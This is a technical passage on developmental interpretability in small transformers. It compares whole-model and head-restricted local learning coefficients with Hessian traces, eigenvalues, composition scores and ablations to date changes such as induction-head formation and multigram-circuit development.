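The loss u²v², used earlier to show that restricted coefficients do not add, also shows how a role can pass from one component to another without changing the loss. If u and v stand for two components and the weights move from (0, b) to the origin and then to (a, 0), the loss stays at zero throughout.

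| Position (u, v) | Loss | LLC of both | LLC of u alone | LLC of v alone | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, b) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2b² |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (a, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2a² |

The whole-model coefficient is 1/2 at every point, but each weight's restricted coefficient again depends on where the other weight is frozen, so the pair of restricted coefficients changes from (1/2, 0) to (0, 1/2). The Hessian trace, 2(u² + v²), falls to zero along the way. If a and b are equal, the trace then returns to its original value, so the dip is visible only if a checkpoint is saved while the trace is below that value.

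The low-loss volume includes the logarithmic factor found earlier only at the origin, a difference the exponent does not capture. Singular learning theory describes this difference with a second number, the *multiplicity*, which is 1 on the arms of the cross and 2 at its centre. The logarithm makes the exponent hard to measure at finite tolerance. The area formula for the cross gives an apparent exponent at the origin of 0.35 at ε = 0.01, 0.41 at ε = 0.0001 and still only 0.45 at ε = 10⁻⁸.

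The difference is much larger with a tethered sampler. With a = b = 10 and the whole-model settings from the reference experiment (nβ = 21.7, γ = 100), the estimate is about 0.49 at either end of the path. At the origin, the tether keeps both weights to about 0.1, so the loss hardly rises and the estimate is about 0.002. The estimate drops below 0.25 once the weights are within about 1.5 of the origin. A handover that doesn't show up in the exact whole-model LLC could therefore still appear as a dip in its estimate, and the dip would depend on the sampling settings as well as the geometry.

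A very small change to the loss can change the exact coefficient. The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* points out that the guarantees of singular learning theory require the singularity to be exact in the limit of infinite data. Adding 10⁻⁶(u² + v²) to the loss raises the exact coefficient at the origin from 1/2 to 1, because the loss then has some curvature in both weights there, but it would not noticeably change the estimate at the settings above.

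Some handovers do not change even the restricted coefficients. For example, if the loss is (u + v − 1)², the weights can move along a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) at zero loss. At every point on this line, the coefficient is 1/2 for u alone, for v alone and for both together, and the Hessian trace is 4. Ablation does detect the handover, because setting u to zero raises the loss by 1 at the start of the line but does not change it at the end.

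Heads in real models do appear to exchange functions. Wang and colleagues found examples of multigrams that moved from first-layer to second-layer heads between steps 8,500 and 50,000. The average loss fell by about 0.74 nats over the same period, so any effect of the exchange on the loss is mixed with the effects of much other learning.

### When a local change is visible

For the average loss, dilution, timing and cancellation fit into one expression. If change i affects a fraction fᵢ of tokens and lowers their loss by Δᵢ, around step τᵢ and with time scale sᵢ, the loss falls at the rate

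Σ (fᵢΔᵢ/4sᵢ) · sech²((t − τᵢ)/2sᵢ)

A change that makes predictions worse has a negative Δᵢ. One change stands out if its peak, fΔ/4s, is large compared with the sum of the others. In the earlier example, where 2% of tokens improve by 1 nat, the peak is 0.00005 nats per step if s is 100 steps, more than half the average rate of 0.00009 over LM3. If s is 1,000 steps, the peak is about a twentieth of that rate.

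A local change is most visible in the loss when it has a large effect on many tokens, when several components change at the same time, and when nothing else compensates. Its effect on the LLC depends on how many directions in weight space become more or less constrained, and on whether their curvature is high enough relative to the tether to affect the estimate. The two signals can therefore rank the same change differently, as they did in LM4, where the LLC turned upwards while the loss kept changing at roughly its earlier pace.

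Some sceptics of the developmental approach doubt that the most important behaviours in large models will resemble induction heads. They expect these behaviours to be spread over a large fraction of the weights and to involve either no real transition or a huge number of tiny ones, of varying size, that average out. They add that transitions are likely to overlap, because each known one occupies a fair share of training on a logarithmic scale.

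A rough calculation shows how much restricting a signal to one head could help. Suppose N transitions of equal size occur at random times, and each takes 5% of the (logarithmic) training period to go from 10% to 90% complete. The overall rate of change then fluctuates around its average by about 38% if N is 100, and by about 4% if N is 10,000. If the 10,000 transitions are divided equally among sixteen heads, with each transition confined to one head, a single head's signal fluctuates by about 15%. This is an improvement, but it does not isolate any single transition. If the transitions varied in size, the largest would stand out more. But if every transition involves all sixteen heads, each head's curve is as smooth as the whole model's, and the model would have to be divided in some other way.

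## Head specialization in a two-layer transformer

In the reference model, the curves of individual heads have turning points at some steps where the whole-model curve does not. Wang and colleagues estimated the weight-restricted LLC of all sixteen heads throughout one training run, and repeated the measurements on three more runs with different random seeds. The sixteen curves look alike at first and then diverge. Heads that end up doing the same kind of work tend to have curves of similar height and shape, with turning points at similar steps.

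### Head types and curve shapes

To check that the curves reflect each head's function, Wang and colleagues determined that function without using the LLC. They recognized previous-token, current-token and induction heads mainly by where they attend. They also replaced each head's output with its average and searched 100,000 samples of training text for the 1,000 token positions where this raised the loss most. A program then tested whether each position fitted a repeated sequence, a bracket pattern, a common sequence with gaps or a common contiguous sequence, in that order.

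Bracket patterns here include quotation marks, "neither ... nor", and questions that start with "Why" and end with a question mark. A head counts as a bracket head if such patterns account for more of its positions than any other pattern does. They account for 98% of the positions for head 1:5, but only 43% for 1:3 and 23% for 0:7. The researchers checked the other positions by hand and found more bracket-like cases for 0:7, such as text in capitals with several spaces on either side.

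| Type at the end of training | Heads | Examples of what they help predict |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | Proper nouns (0:1), dates (0:4) |
| Current-token | 0:5 | Role not fully understood |
| Multigram, first layer | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 0:7 | Prepositional phrases (0:0), text after a quotation (0:6), closing brackets (0:7) |
| Multigram, second layer | 1:0 to 1:5 | Prices and time spans (1:0), phrases from news articles (1:4), closing brackets (1:5) |
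| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | Repeated sequences, especially in code (1:6) |

Wang and colleagues joined each head's curve on the training data to its curve on code, then ran four clustering algorithms, which group similar curves without knowing the head types. In the second layer, the algorithms consistently separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. That layer has 28 possible pairs of heads, so the match is unlikely to be luck. With four groups, the multigram heads split into three pairs. One pair was the two bracket heads, 1:3 and 1:5, but the researchers found no obvious difference in function between the other two pairs.

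The match is less close in the first layer. Clustering into two groups puts multigram head 0:0 with the previous-token and current-token heads. Clustering into three puts either 0:0 or the current-token head in its own group, depending on the algorithm. Head 0:0 played an unusual role early in training, which may be why its curve differs from the others.

Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups by looking at the curves, because standard measures of cluster quality were uninformative with only eight curves per layer. This makes the agreement with the types somewhat less impressive than a fully automatic match. However, groups fitted to the first run also sorted most heads correctly in the other three. The exceptions included a previous-token head that was placed in the current-token group in one run and a current-token head that did not separate from the rest in another.

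Baker and colleagues later recovered much of the classification from susceptibilities measured at the end of training. They computed each head's response to many individual tokens and looked for the main patterns of variation across the heads in each layer. The strongest pattern is common to all heads. In all four runs, the second gives one sign to the previous-token, current-token and induction heads and the opposite sign to all the others. The probability of picking the right three heads in the first layer and two in the second at random is 1 in 1,568.

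That second pattern accounts for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, so the difference between head types is a small part of what the susceptibilities measure. A third pattern picks out the three bracket heads and two others, one of which is 1:4, though it is unclear why 1:4 belongs there. Baker and colleagues used the same kind of sampler on the same models, so an error in the sampling itself would not show up in their result.

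### Memorization and the height of the curves

Multigram heads that have memorized more distinct sequences have higher final coefficients. Bracket heads memorize the fewest and have lower coefficients than heads that mostly store ordinary word sequences. Induction heads can continue any repeated sequence, but their coefficients also end low because a short rule describes what they do. Wang and colleagues conclude that the coefficient roughly follows the length of the description needed for a head's behaviour.

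The evidence for this is a correlation across eleven multigram heads. The count includes only distinct sequences among the 1,000 positions where ablation harms prediction most, so it measures the variety of a head's most important predictions. It would be too low for a head that stored many sequences of minor importance.

If this reading is right, a head's curve can fall while the head becomes more useful. For example, a head might replace a long list of memorized sequences with a simple rule that lowers the loss further. Wang and colleagues associate rising curves with rapid specialization and falling curves with later refinement. They note that a falling coefficient is consistent with forgetting, but are wary of the word because its meaning is unclear.

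### Restricting the data alone

Wang and colleagues also left all the weights free and changed only the text. They used three general collections of English, abstracts of scientific papers in four fields, text in several human languages, and code in several programming languages. Except for those from code, the curves look like the ordinary whole-model curve shifted up or down. Among the scientific fields, mathematics has the highest values, followed by computer science, physics and economics.

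A constant gap between two curves means that the difference between the two kinds of text arises early and then hardly changes. The curves therefore turn at about the same steps, so switching text collections adds little information about timing. Around LM3, however, the fall is deeper for scientific text and continues into LM4, while for some other collections it flattens out or comes slightly earlier, which the researchers attribute mainly to their sampling settings.

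Code is the exception, and its curve highlights the development of induction. Wang and colleagues also measured the two-layer model against the predictions of simpler models. With a zero-layer model, the curve highlighted the stage in which the two-layer model learns bigrams, and with a one-layer model, it highlighted the multigram stage.

Even a well-chosen data source gives only one curve for the whole model, so it can't separate two heads that respond to the same kind of text. Restricting the weights alone doesn't always separate them either. On the training distribution, the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, have nearly identical coefficients at the end of training, but on code the coefficient of 1:6 is clearly higher.

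That difference led Wang and colleagues to predict that 1:6 had specialized in the repeated patterns typical of code. They looked at the text where ablating each head worsened the model's predictions most. The examples for 1:6 contained more punctuation and special characters, while those for 1:7 were less syntactic.

### Two induction heads with different dates

The code-restricted curves for heads 1:7 and 1:6 each have an inflection point and then a peak, and 1:7 reaches both several thousand steps before 1:6. Wang and colleagues generally interpret such turning points as the time when a structure finishes developing, which would mean that 1:7 finishes well before 1:6.

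The researchers checked this with the in-context learning score, which drops as the model learns to use earlier text. They measured the score throughout training with head 1:7 ablated, so any remaining drop should come mostly from head 1:6. That drop coincided with the peak in 1:6's code-restricted curve. When they ablated 1:6 instead, the drop coincided with the peak for 1:7.

This is a fairly strong check because ablation needs no sampling, so a sampler artifact would be unlikely to produce the same order and dates in both measurements. Ablating one head may change how the other behaves, but that alone would not explain why the dates match the peaks.

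The joint curve for both heads has only one peak, at the end of the drop in the intact model's score. That drop can't end until the slower head, 1:6, has nearly finished, so the joint peak probably reflects 1:6 more than 1:7. The whole-model LLC has no boundary between the two heads' dates.

The gap between the two induction heads may be particular to this run. Two of the four runs have only one induction head and one previous-token head, so they cannot show such a gap. In the remaining run, the two induction heads are 1:1 and 1:3. Random initialization therefore affects which heads become induction heads and how many do, and there is no reason to expect a gap of the same length in every run.

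"Several thousand steps" is also the interval between two completion points, and other signals of induction begin to change much earlier. A head can read what an earlier head wrote only if the two use overlapping directions in the residual stream, and a *composition score* measures this overlap from the weights. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the score between the induction and previous-token heads climbs gradually from about step 2,000 and steepens around step 8,500.

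They also tracked each head's average susceptibility to tokens that continue a repeated sequence. This average starts to rise slowly at about step 2,000, then rises quickly starting sometime before step 10,000. In their plots of the susceptibilities, induction tokens separate from other tokens between steps 9,000 and 17,500. This suggests that the induction circuit develops slowly over thousands of steps, with a faster phase in LM4. The order of the two heads is better established than any single step at which the circuit forms.

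### Runs without a fall in the whole-model LLC

The head curves and the whole-model curve also differ in the further runs. Wang and colleagues report that some of their four runs have no LM3, the stage in which the whole-model LLC falls. In every run, however, the weight-restricted LLCs of the multigram heads begin to fall after LM2.

Several heads therefore show a change that can be dated, but the whole-model curve has no matching downturn. A natural explanation is that other parts of the model become more constrained at the same time and offset the fall. Wang and colleagues do not test this explanation. Restricted coefficients do not add up to the whole-model LLC, so the heads' falls might also barely affect it even if nothing else changed.

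Noise is another possible explanation. The fall in LM3 was small even in the original run, and Wang and colleagues used four sampling chains per estimate, compared with twenty for the original curve. All else being equal, their random error would be about 2.2 times as large, which could hide a shallow dip in a whole-model curve. However, noise would not explain why the multigram heads' curves fall in every run.

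The missing stage also conflicts with the earlier result of Hoogland and colleagues, who found LM1 to LM4 in all five of their runs. The two groups of runs used different sampling settings, and differences in how the stages are defined may also contribute to the conflict. Hoogland and colleagues' rule can place a boundary where the curve only slows down, whereas Wang and colleagues define LM3 by a falling LLC. A run in which the LLC pauses without falling could therefore meet the first definition but not the second.

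The finding that the heads share a turning point is therefore more reliable than the claim that the whole-model curve does not show it. Settling the second claim would require whole-model curves for the same runs, with more chains and both sets of sampling settings.

### First-layer heads that begin to support the second layer

Up to about LM3, the two-layer model behaves much like a one-layer model. Heads in both layers memorize simple multigrams, such as the pieces of a common word. Learning more complex patterns may require the layers to work together, and Wang and colleagues expected this to displace some of what first-layer heads had memorized.

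To look for the displacement, they measured each head's coefficient against the predictions of a one-layer model, which reflect only simple patterns. Early in training, the coefficient curves resemble those for ordinary text. They separate around LM3, when the coefficients of the first-layer multigram heads begin to fall while those of second-layer heads still rise. The second-layer coefficients start to fall in LM5, but much less steeply.

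The previous-token, current-token and induction heads also lose much of their information about simple patterns relative to their information about ordinary text. At step 8,500 they still help predict simple multigrams, but later they do other work, which explains the decline. The decline in the first-layer multigram heads is harder to explain, because ablations show that these heads are mainly involved in multigram prediction throughout training.

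Head 0:7 may have changed its role during training. At step 8,500, ablating it harms the completion of words such as "transient", "transactions" and "transformation". At the end of training, ablating it mostly harms the prediction of closing brackets, and those words are no longer among the most affected. The second-layer head 1:5 specializes in the same bracket patterns. It attends mainly to the opening bracket that needs closing, while 0:7 spreads its attention more widely.

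#### The test with nested brackets

This pattern suggested that 0:7 and the other first-layer multigram heads had started to supply information to second-layer heads such as 1:5. Ordinary ablation can't test that, because it removes everything the first-layer heads do, including their direct effect on the output. Wang and colleagues used *path patching*, which isolates one route through the model:

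1. Run the model with the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads replaced by their averages, and save the output of head 1:5.
2. Run the intact model on the same text, but insert the saved output in place of 1:5's normal one.
3. Record how much the loss rises.

In the second run, the first-layer heads work normally for everything except 1:5, so any rise in the loss must come from what 1:5 does without them.

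The researchers applied this to artificial sentences with parentheses, some of them nested, as in "(the house (on the hill) was empty)". Nested parentheses are harder because the model has to keep track of which ones have not been closed. On these sentences, removing the first-layer heads' input to 1:5 began to raise the loss at about the time that the other evidence suggested a change of role. On sentences without nesting, removing this input raised the loss during LM4, but the effect was small by the end of LM5.

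This result is the most direct evidence for the new role because it shows that head 1:5 uses what the first-layer heads provide. But it covers only one second-layer head and one kind of artificial sentence. The first-layer heads were ablated together, so the result does not show how much of the effect comes from head 0:7.

#### Composition scores between the layers

Composition scores extend the picture to the other heads. Suppose the matrix W_OV describes what a first-layer head writes to the residual stream, and W_QK describes how a second-layer head decides where to attend. The *K-composition score*, which concerns the information that a head uses to decide which positions to attend to, is

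‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is zero if the second head ignores every direction in which the first one writes. In the reference model's 256-dimensional residual stream, two heads with randomly oriented weights would score about 1/16.

The scores between the multigram heads of the two layers fall during LM2 and begin to rise again in LM4. Each first-layer head's scores with the second-layer multigram heads move closely together. Over the same period, the multigram heads' composition with the induction heads starts to decline. Wang and colleagues call this pattern of cooperation the *multigram circuit*.

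A composition score depends only on weights, so it shows that two heads could communicate, but not whether the model uses the connection. Path patching shows that the model does use it, but only for head 1:5. Together they are good evidence for a change of role that begins around LM3 and continues through LM4. They don't place the change at a single point in training, because the coefficient on simple patterns changes direction in LM3 and the composition scores do so later.

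In the original run, the change begins at about the same time as the fall in the whole-model LLC. Hoogland and colleagues had suggested that interaction between heads might cause that fall, and the multigram circuit is a plausible example of such interaction. But the multigram heads' ordinary restricted curves also fall in the runs where the whole-model LLC does not. The clustering results make it likely, but do not prove, that the circuit forms in those runs too. If it does, its formation is not enough to produce a visible fall in the whole-model LLC.

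### Roles that pass between heads

Some changes are visible only in the heads' behavior. At step 8,500, head 0:0 spreads its attention over the single spaces in the preceding text, so Wang and colleagues call it a "space head". By the end of training, it has largely stopped doing this and is an ordinary multigram head. Wang and colleagues suggest that its early role may explain why its weight-restricted curve differs from those of the other first-layer multigram heads from LM1 to LM3.

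Ablation shows the difference more clearly. For much of training, removing 0:0 raises the loss far more than removing any other first-layer multigram head, and the gap closes only in LM5. The restricted LLC better indicates what 0:0 will become, because its curve for 0:0 is shaped like those of the other multigram heads, though it is higher. The two methods therefore suggest different times for when 0:0 stops behaving unusually, and neither shows when it loses its space role.

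Spaces remain important after head 0:0 changes. Wang, Baker and colleagues found that the model gradually learns to distinguish spaces by how many spaces precede them. The susceptibilities for spaces and line breaks begin to change in both layers around step 1,000. By step 9,000, spaces that follow a run of other spaces form a separate cluster in the plots, and by the end of training they are arranged roughly by run length. This ability seems to involve many heads.

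Neither study tested whether the early role moved from 0:0 to the wider group. The timing allows for this, but the group's responses were already changing while 0:0 was still attending to spaces. The prominence of spaces depends on the vocabulary, which encodes many spaces separately from the words that follow them.

The clearest transfer involves the word "ago". At step 8,500, Wang and colleagues found that ablating 0:0 harms predictions of phrases such as "years ago" and "one year ago", while 1:0 seems to play no part. By the end of training, 1:0 handles these phrases, and 0:0 still handles "ago" only where it completes a longer word, such as "Santiago" or "archipelago". Similarly, 1:1 takes over from 0:7 in completing comparisons that begin with "more".

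These transfers come from comparing two checkpoints 41,500 steps apart, so the change could have been abrupt or taken most of that time. The method also covers only each head's 1,000 most affected positions, so a phrase can drop off one head's list because other phrases have become more important. "Years ago" appears on the list for 1:0, which makes a real transfer more likely in that case.

The current-token head, 0:5, has a temporary role whose timing is known more precisely. Its composition with the second-layer multigram heads rises sharply towards the end of LM4 and falls just as sharply early in LM5. The increase in loss from ablating it also peaks during LM4. These changes occur close to the whole-model boundary at step 17,000, but Wang and colleagues do not yet understand what the head does, and no experiment connects its change to that boundary.

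### Which signals show each change

When Wang and colleagues say that development may be "hidden", they mean hidden from the training loss. They say this about the stages that the whole-model LLC reveals, and do not claim that changes in individual heads are also hidden from the whole-model LLC. That claim is an inference from comparing the two sets of curves.

The induction heads come closest to a hidden transition in this second sense, because each has its own peak and the whole-model LLC has no boundary between them. The multigram heads have a turning point in every run, but the whole-model curves are too uncertain to rule out a small dip. The transfer of "ago" does not yet qualify because nobody has measured how quickly it happened.

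In the table, "not settled" means the published measurements do not determine whether the signal shows the event. The average loss is often marked this way because Wang and colleagues seldom compare individual head events with it.

| Event | Restricted LLC | Whole-model LLC | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head 1:7 develops before 1:6 | Separate peaks on code, several thousand steps apart | No boundary between them | Keeps falling without separating them |
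| Multigram heads' coefficients begin to fall after LM2 | Turning point in all four runs | Falls in some runs only | Not settled |
| First-layer multigram heads begin to support the second layer | Falls from LM3 when the data come from a one-layer model | Falls at a similar time in the original run; cause not settled | Not settled |
| Head 0:0 loses its role with spaces | Differs from similar heads during LM1 to LM3; link not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
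| "Ago" moves from 0:0 to 1:0 | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Head 0:5 briefly composes with second-layer multigram heads | Not settled | Boundary at a similar time; link not settled | Not settled |

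## Curvature of the whole model and of single heads

The heads' restricted learning coefficients do not add up to the whole-model LLC, so they do not show whether a rise elsewhere offset a fall in some heads. The Hessian trace does add up across components because it is a sum over single weights. Wang and colleagues estimated it for the whole reference model and for single heads, which gives a second comparison of local and whole-model timing. The trace uses second derivatives at the checkpoint itself, while the LLC estimator uses gradients at many nearby weight settings, so the two methods are unlikely to have the same errors.

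### Estimating the trace with random vectors

The full Hessian of the reference model has about 11 trillion entries. Researchers avoid computing it by using Hutchinson's estimator:

1. Draw a vector z with one entry per weight, each +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Compute the product Hz, where H is the Hessian. It gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction z.
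3. Multiply each entry of Hz by the matching entry of z and add up the results. The sum is zᵀHz.
4. Repeat with new vectors and take the average.

The second step costs roughly two backward passes through the model, according to Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Curvature*.

The average equals the trace because zᵀHz is the sum of all terms Hᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ. When i = j, zᵢzⱼ is always 1, so these terms add up to the trace. When i ≠ j, zᵢzⱼ is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so these terms average to zero. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) gives the same derivation in matrix form and notes that vectors of ±1 produce less noise than Gaussian ones when the matrix is sparse or nearly diagonal.

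For example, all four second derivatives of the loss (u + v)² are 2. The vector (1, 1) gives 8 and (1, −1) gives 0, and their average is the trace, 4. For u² + v², which has no cross terms, either vector gives 4. The noise therefore comes from the off-diagonal entries.

Wang and colleagues used 100 data samples and 50 random vectors. Using fewer made the curves noisier but otherwise changed little, whereas the LLC estimates depended on careful tuning. Even with 50 vectors, the noise can be large. An *eigenvalue* of the Hessian is the curvature along one of its principal directions, and the largest they saw during training was about 5,000. If a direction that steep involves many weights, it alone gives an average over 50 vectors a standard deviation of about 5,000 × √(2/50) = 1,000.

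### Why head traces add up

Wang and colleagues restrict the trace to one head by treating the loss as a function of that head's weights only. In the estimator, this means setting the entries of z for all other weights to zero. The restricted trace is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each of the head's weights.

If every weight belongs to exactly one block, the block traces add up to the whole:

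tr(H) = tr(H₁) + tr(H₂) + … + tr(H_K)

Here H_k is the part of the Hessian that involves only the weights in block k. The equation holds at any checkpoint, even one that is not a local minimum, if all the traces are computed on the same text. Subtracting the sixteen head traces from the whole-model trace therefore gives the trace of everything else, including the token and position tables.

This makes it possible to measure cancellation directly. Suppose that between two checkpoints the traces of five heads each fall by 60, those of ten heads each rise by 25, one head stays the same, and the trace of the remaining weights rises by 60. The whole-model trace rises by only 10, but the absolute changes sum to 610, so 98% of the change cancels. Wang and colleagues compare the shapes of the curves and do not report how much of the change cancels. With errors as large as the one calculated above,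 measuring small differences would also require many more random vectors.

The trace is also a weighted average across kinds of data. If 5% of the training text is code, the trace on the full distribution is 0.05 times the trace on code plus 0.95 times the trace on everything else. A rise from 1,000 to 2,000 in the code trace raises the full trace by only 50.

The traces of the model's parts sum to the trace of the whole model because the trace leaves out the cross terms between weights. The table compares the trace, the LLC and the largest eigenvalue at the origin for two losses.

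| Loss | Trace for u | Trace for v | Whole trace | Largest eigenvalue | Whole LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

The traces are the same even though u and v can compensate for each other only in the second loss. If two heads began to interact without changing either one's own curvature, no trace would change. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) found large cross terms in a toy attention model at the start, middle and end of training. These were between the query and key weights, which together determine where a head attends.

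Curvature can also cancel within a single head, because the loss curves downwards in some directions. For example, the loss u² − v² has a trace of zero, although it curves in both directions. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found persistent negative curvature in all their language-model training runs, with models of up to 787 million parameters. The negative eigenvalues were smaller in magnitude than the largest positive one, but there may be many of them. A head's curvature can therefore change even if its trace stays flat.

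### The largest eigenvalue

Many studies of curvature track only the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, often called *sharpness*. The standard method is power iteration, which starts from a random direction, multiplies it by the Hessian, rescales the result to length one and repeats until the direction converges. Ramasinghe and colleagues start each calculation from the direction they found at the previous training step. They then need fewer than five Hessian-vector products per step, which makes tracking feasible for models with billions of parameters.

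The largest eigenvalue of the whole model is at least as large as that of any head, because it is the maximum of zᵀHz over all unit vectors z, including those that are zero outside the head. If there are no cross terms between blocks, it equals the largest eigenvalue among the blocks. Suppose three such blocks have largest eigenvalues of 50, 20 and 10. If the second doubles to 40 and all other eigenvalues stay fixed, the whole-model value stays at 50, while the whole-model trace rises by 20. The largest eigenvalue of the whole model therefore tends to follow the sharpest component and may not reflect a change in any other.

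Curvature also depends on the optimizer. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, steps along a direction with curvature above 2/η overshoot by more each time. During training, the largest curvature often settles near this limit, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. Adam and similar optimizers rescale the step for each weight, so the relevant quantity is the largest eigenvalue of a Hessian rescaled to match (the *preconditioned* Hessian).

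Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, tracked whole-model sharpness in GPT-style transformers. It fell while the learning rate warmed up, stayed level while the rate was constant, and rose when the rate decayed. A turning point in sharpness can therefore come from the learning-rate schedule rather than from what the model is learning. Ramasinghe and colleagues found that sudden rises in preconditioned sharpness also coincide with training instabilities, which would be easy to mistake for a change in the model's structure.

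### Traces in the reference model

The whole-model trace of the reference model appears to show two of the LLC's four stage boundaries, the transitions from LM1 to LM2 and from LM3 to LM4. It does not separate LM2 from LM3. After LM4, the LLC mostly levels off while the trace keeps rising.

The agreement between the trace and the LLC at the end of LM1 is especially useful because the LLC boundary there depends on the plateau rule's tolerance, and the trace needs no sampling around the checkpoint. The trace does not similarly support the LLC's peak at 6,500 steps, when the multigram heads' coefficients begin to fall.

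The trace and the LLC estimate may disagree after LM4 only because they measure different things. If the curvature in one direction doubles from 20 to 40, that direction's contribution to the trace doubles, but its contribution to the LLC estimate rises only from 0.41 to 0.45 with the settings Hoogland and colleagues used for the language model. Curvature could therefore increase in directions that already matter without many new directions becoming constrained. Kalra and colleagues found that sharpness also increases over training in much larger models, including the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. Steadily rising curvature is thus weak evidence that new structure is forming.

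#### Traces of individual heads

In the first layer, the traces partly separate the head types, and some of their changes match changes in composition scores:

- The two previous-token heads, 0:1 and 0:4, have a plateau in the middle of training that lasts until their composition with the induction heads is strongest.
- The multigram heads share a peak around the end of LM2 or LM3, near a turning point in their own composition scores.
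- The current-token head, 0:5, stands out mainly by the size of its trace. Its plateau ends at about the time of its brief spike in composition.

These matches are reassuring because composition scores do not depend on the loss, but they are loose, and Wang and colleagues made them by eye.

The peak in the multigram heads is the best candidate for a transition that whole-model curvature hides, but noise makes it hard to tell whether the peak falls at the end of LM2 or the end of LM3. The whole-model trace has a boundary only at the end of LM3, so the transition is hidden only if the peak falls at the end of LM2. In that case, because the whole-model trace is a sum that includes the heads' trace, the fall in the heads' trace after the peak must be small compared with other changes in the total, or a rise elsewhere must offset it.

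The second layer is more ambiguous. Most of its multigram heads have traces of similar shape, but induction head 1:6 could plausibly belong with them. The trace of the other induction head, 1:7, peaks later than the rest.

Head 1:6 has two peaks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second could be a separate turning point, the end of a plateau that began at the first peak, or an artifact of the unstable estimates. For heads 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5, the end of a noisy plateau might mark when a change occurs, but it is unclear whether head 1:6 has a plateau.

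The choice affects the order of the two induction heads. If the first peak of 1:6 marks the end of its development, the trace puts 1:6 before 1:7. The code-restricted LLC and the ablation experiments both give the opposite order, and the ablations are better evidence about function than an ambiguous peak in curvature.

A code-restricted trace might have resolved this, since the LLC separates the two heads most clearly on code. But the traces on code were much noisier, did not respond to most of the stage boundaries, and gave no information beyond the traces on ordinary text. Some earlier runs with less compute were less noisy, which suggests a problem with the method. Wang and colleagues consider the code results inconclusive, so curvature does not independently support the separate dates of the two induction heads.

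### The Fisher trace and the Hessian rank

Wang and colleagues tried two related measures. The *Fisher information matrix* measures how strongly the model's probability distribution responds to changes in its weights. Its trace is the expected squared length of the gradient of log p(x), where x is a text drawn from the model. Like the Hessian trace, it is a sum over weights, but its terms are never negative, so they cannot cancel.

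The researchers estimated the Fisher trace using the fact that the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian of the average loss when the texts come from the model itself. They generated 30 texts at each checkpoint and applied Hutchinson's estimator with five random vectors. The resulting curve had largely the same shape as the Hessian trace but was noisier, in part because every checkpoint needed new texts. They therefore measured the Fisher trace only for the whole model, so it provides no information about the timing of individual heads.

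The *Hessian rank* is the number of principal directions with nonzero curvature. It is more closely related to the LLC, because half the rank is a lower bound on the LLC at a local minimum. For the loss w₁² + w₂⁴, the rank at the minimum is 1, so the bound is 1/2, while the LLC is 3/4. The bound is lower because w₂ affects the loss only at fourth order and so doesn't count toward the rank.

In practice, an eigenvalue is never exactly zero, so researchers count those above a threshold. Wang and colleagues used a polynomial that is close to 0 for eigenvalues below the threshold and close to 1 for those above it. They applied it to the Hessian and estimated the trace of the result, which approximates the count. The polynomial had degree 100, and the estimate used three data samples and a single random vector.

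They set the threshold in two ways:

- **Fixed:** The threshold was 500 throughout training. The curve somewhat resembled the Hessian trace but barely changed early in training.
- **Adaptive:** The threshold was 7% of the largest eigenvalue in absolute value at each checkpoint. The resulting curve had no clear interpretation.

Both the fixed and the adaptive threshold can distort the count. A direction with a curvature of 100 is far below the fixed threshold, yet it would contribute 0.48 of a possible 0.5 to the whole-model LLC estimate. With the adaptive threshold, eigenvalues of 100, 20 and 10 all count because the threshold is 7. If the largest rises to 400, the threshold rises to 28 and the count drops from three to one, although the other two eigenvalues have not changed.

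Wang and colleagues call the rank results inconclusive because the curves miss boundaries that the LLC, the Hessian trace and the model's behavior all show, and because the two thresholds give different results. The problem could be the estimation or the rank itself, which cannot distinguish a fourth-order direction from a completely flat one. They suggest first testing the rank in a model small enough that every eigenvalue can be computed exactly. They did not try to estimate the rank for single heads.

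### Curvature in the regression transformer

Curvature and the LLC disagree more sharply in the small transformer that Hoogland and colleagues trained on linear-regression problems. This model has about 50,000 parameters, and the LLC divides its training into five stages, LR1 to LR5, with boundaries at steps 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the Hessian trace and the largest eigenvalues on a batch of 1,024 samples.

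| Period | LLC | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| First part of LR2 | Rises | Rises |
| From about step 20,000 to the end of LR2 | Rises | Falls |
| First part of LR3 | Falls | Falls |
| From about step 120,000 | Falls until step 320,000 | Begins to rise |

In this model, the Hessian measures miss three of the four LLC boundaries. The turn at about 120,000 steps is close to the boundary at 126,000, but the turn at 20,000 falls in the middle of a stage. Curvature also seems to miss the boundaries at 1,000 and 40,000 steps, which are clearly visible in the loss, the simplest whole-model signal.

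Hoogland and colleagues attribute the difference to the largest eigenvalues, which dominate the Hessian measures. Suppose the curvature of one direction rises from 100 to 200 while ten directions with a curvature of 5 become completely flat. The trace rises by 50, but the exact LLC falls by 5 because ten directions no longer count. Such changes would explain how the two curves can move in opposite directions at the start of LR4. Hoogland and colleagues measured only whole-model curvature, so their experiment helps in choosing between curvature and the LLC but does not address the timing of single heads.

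### Curvature by block type in larger models

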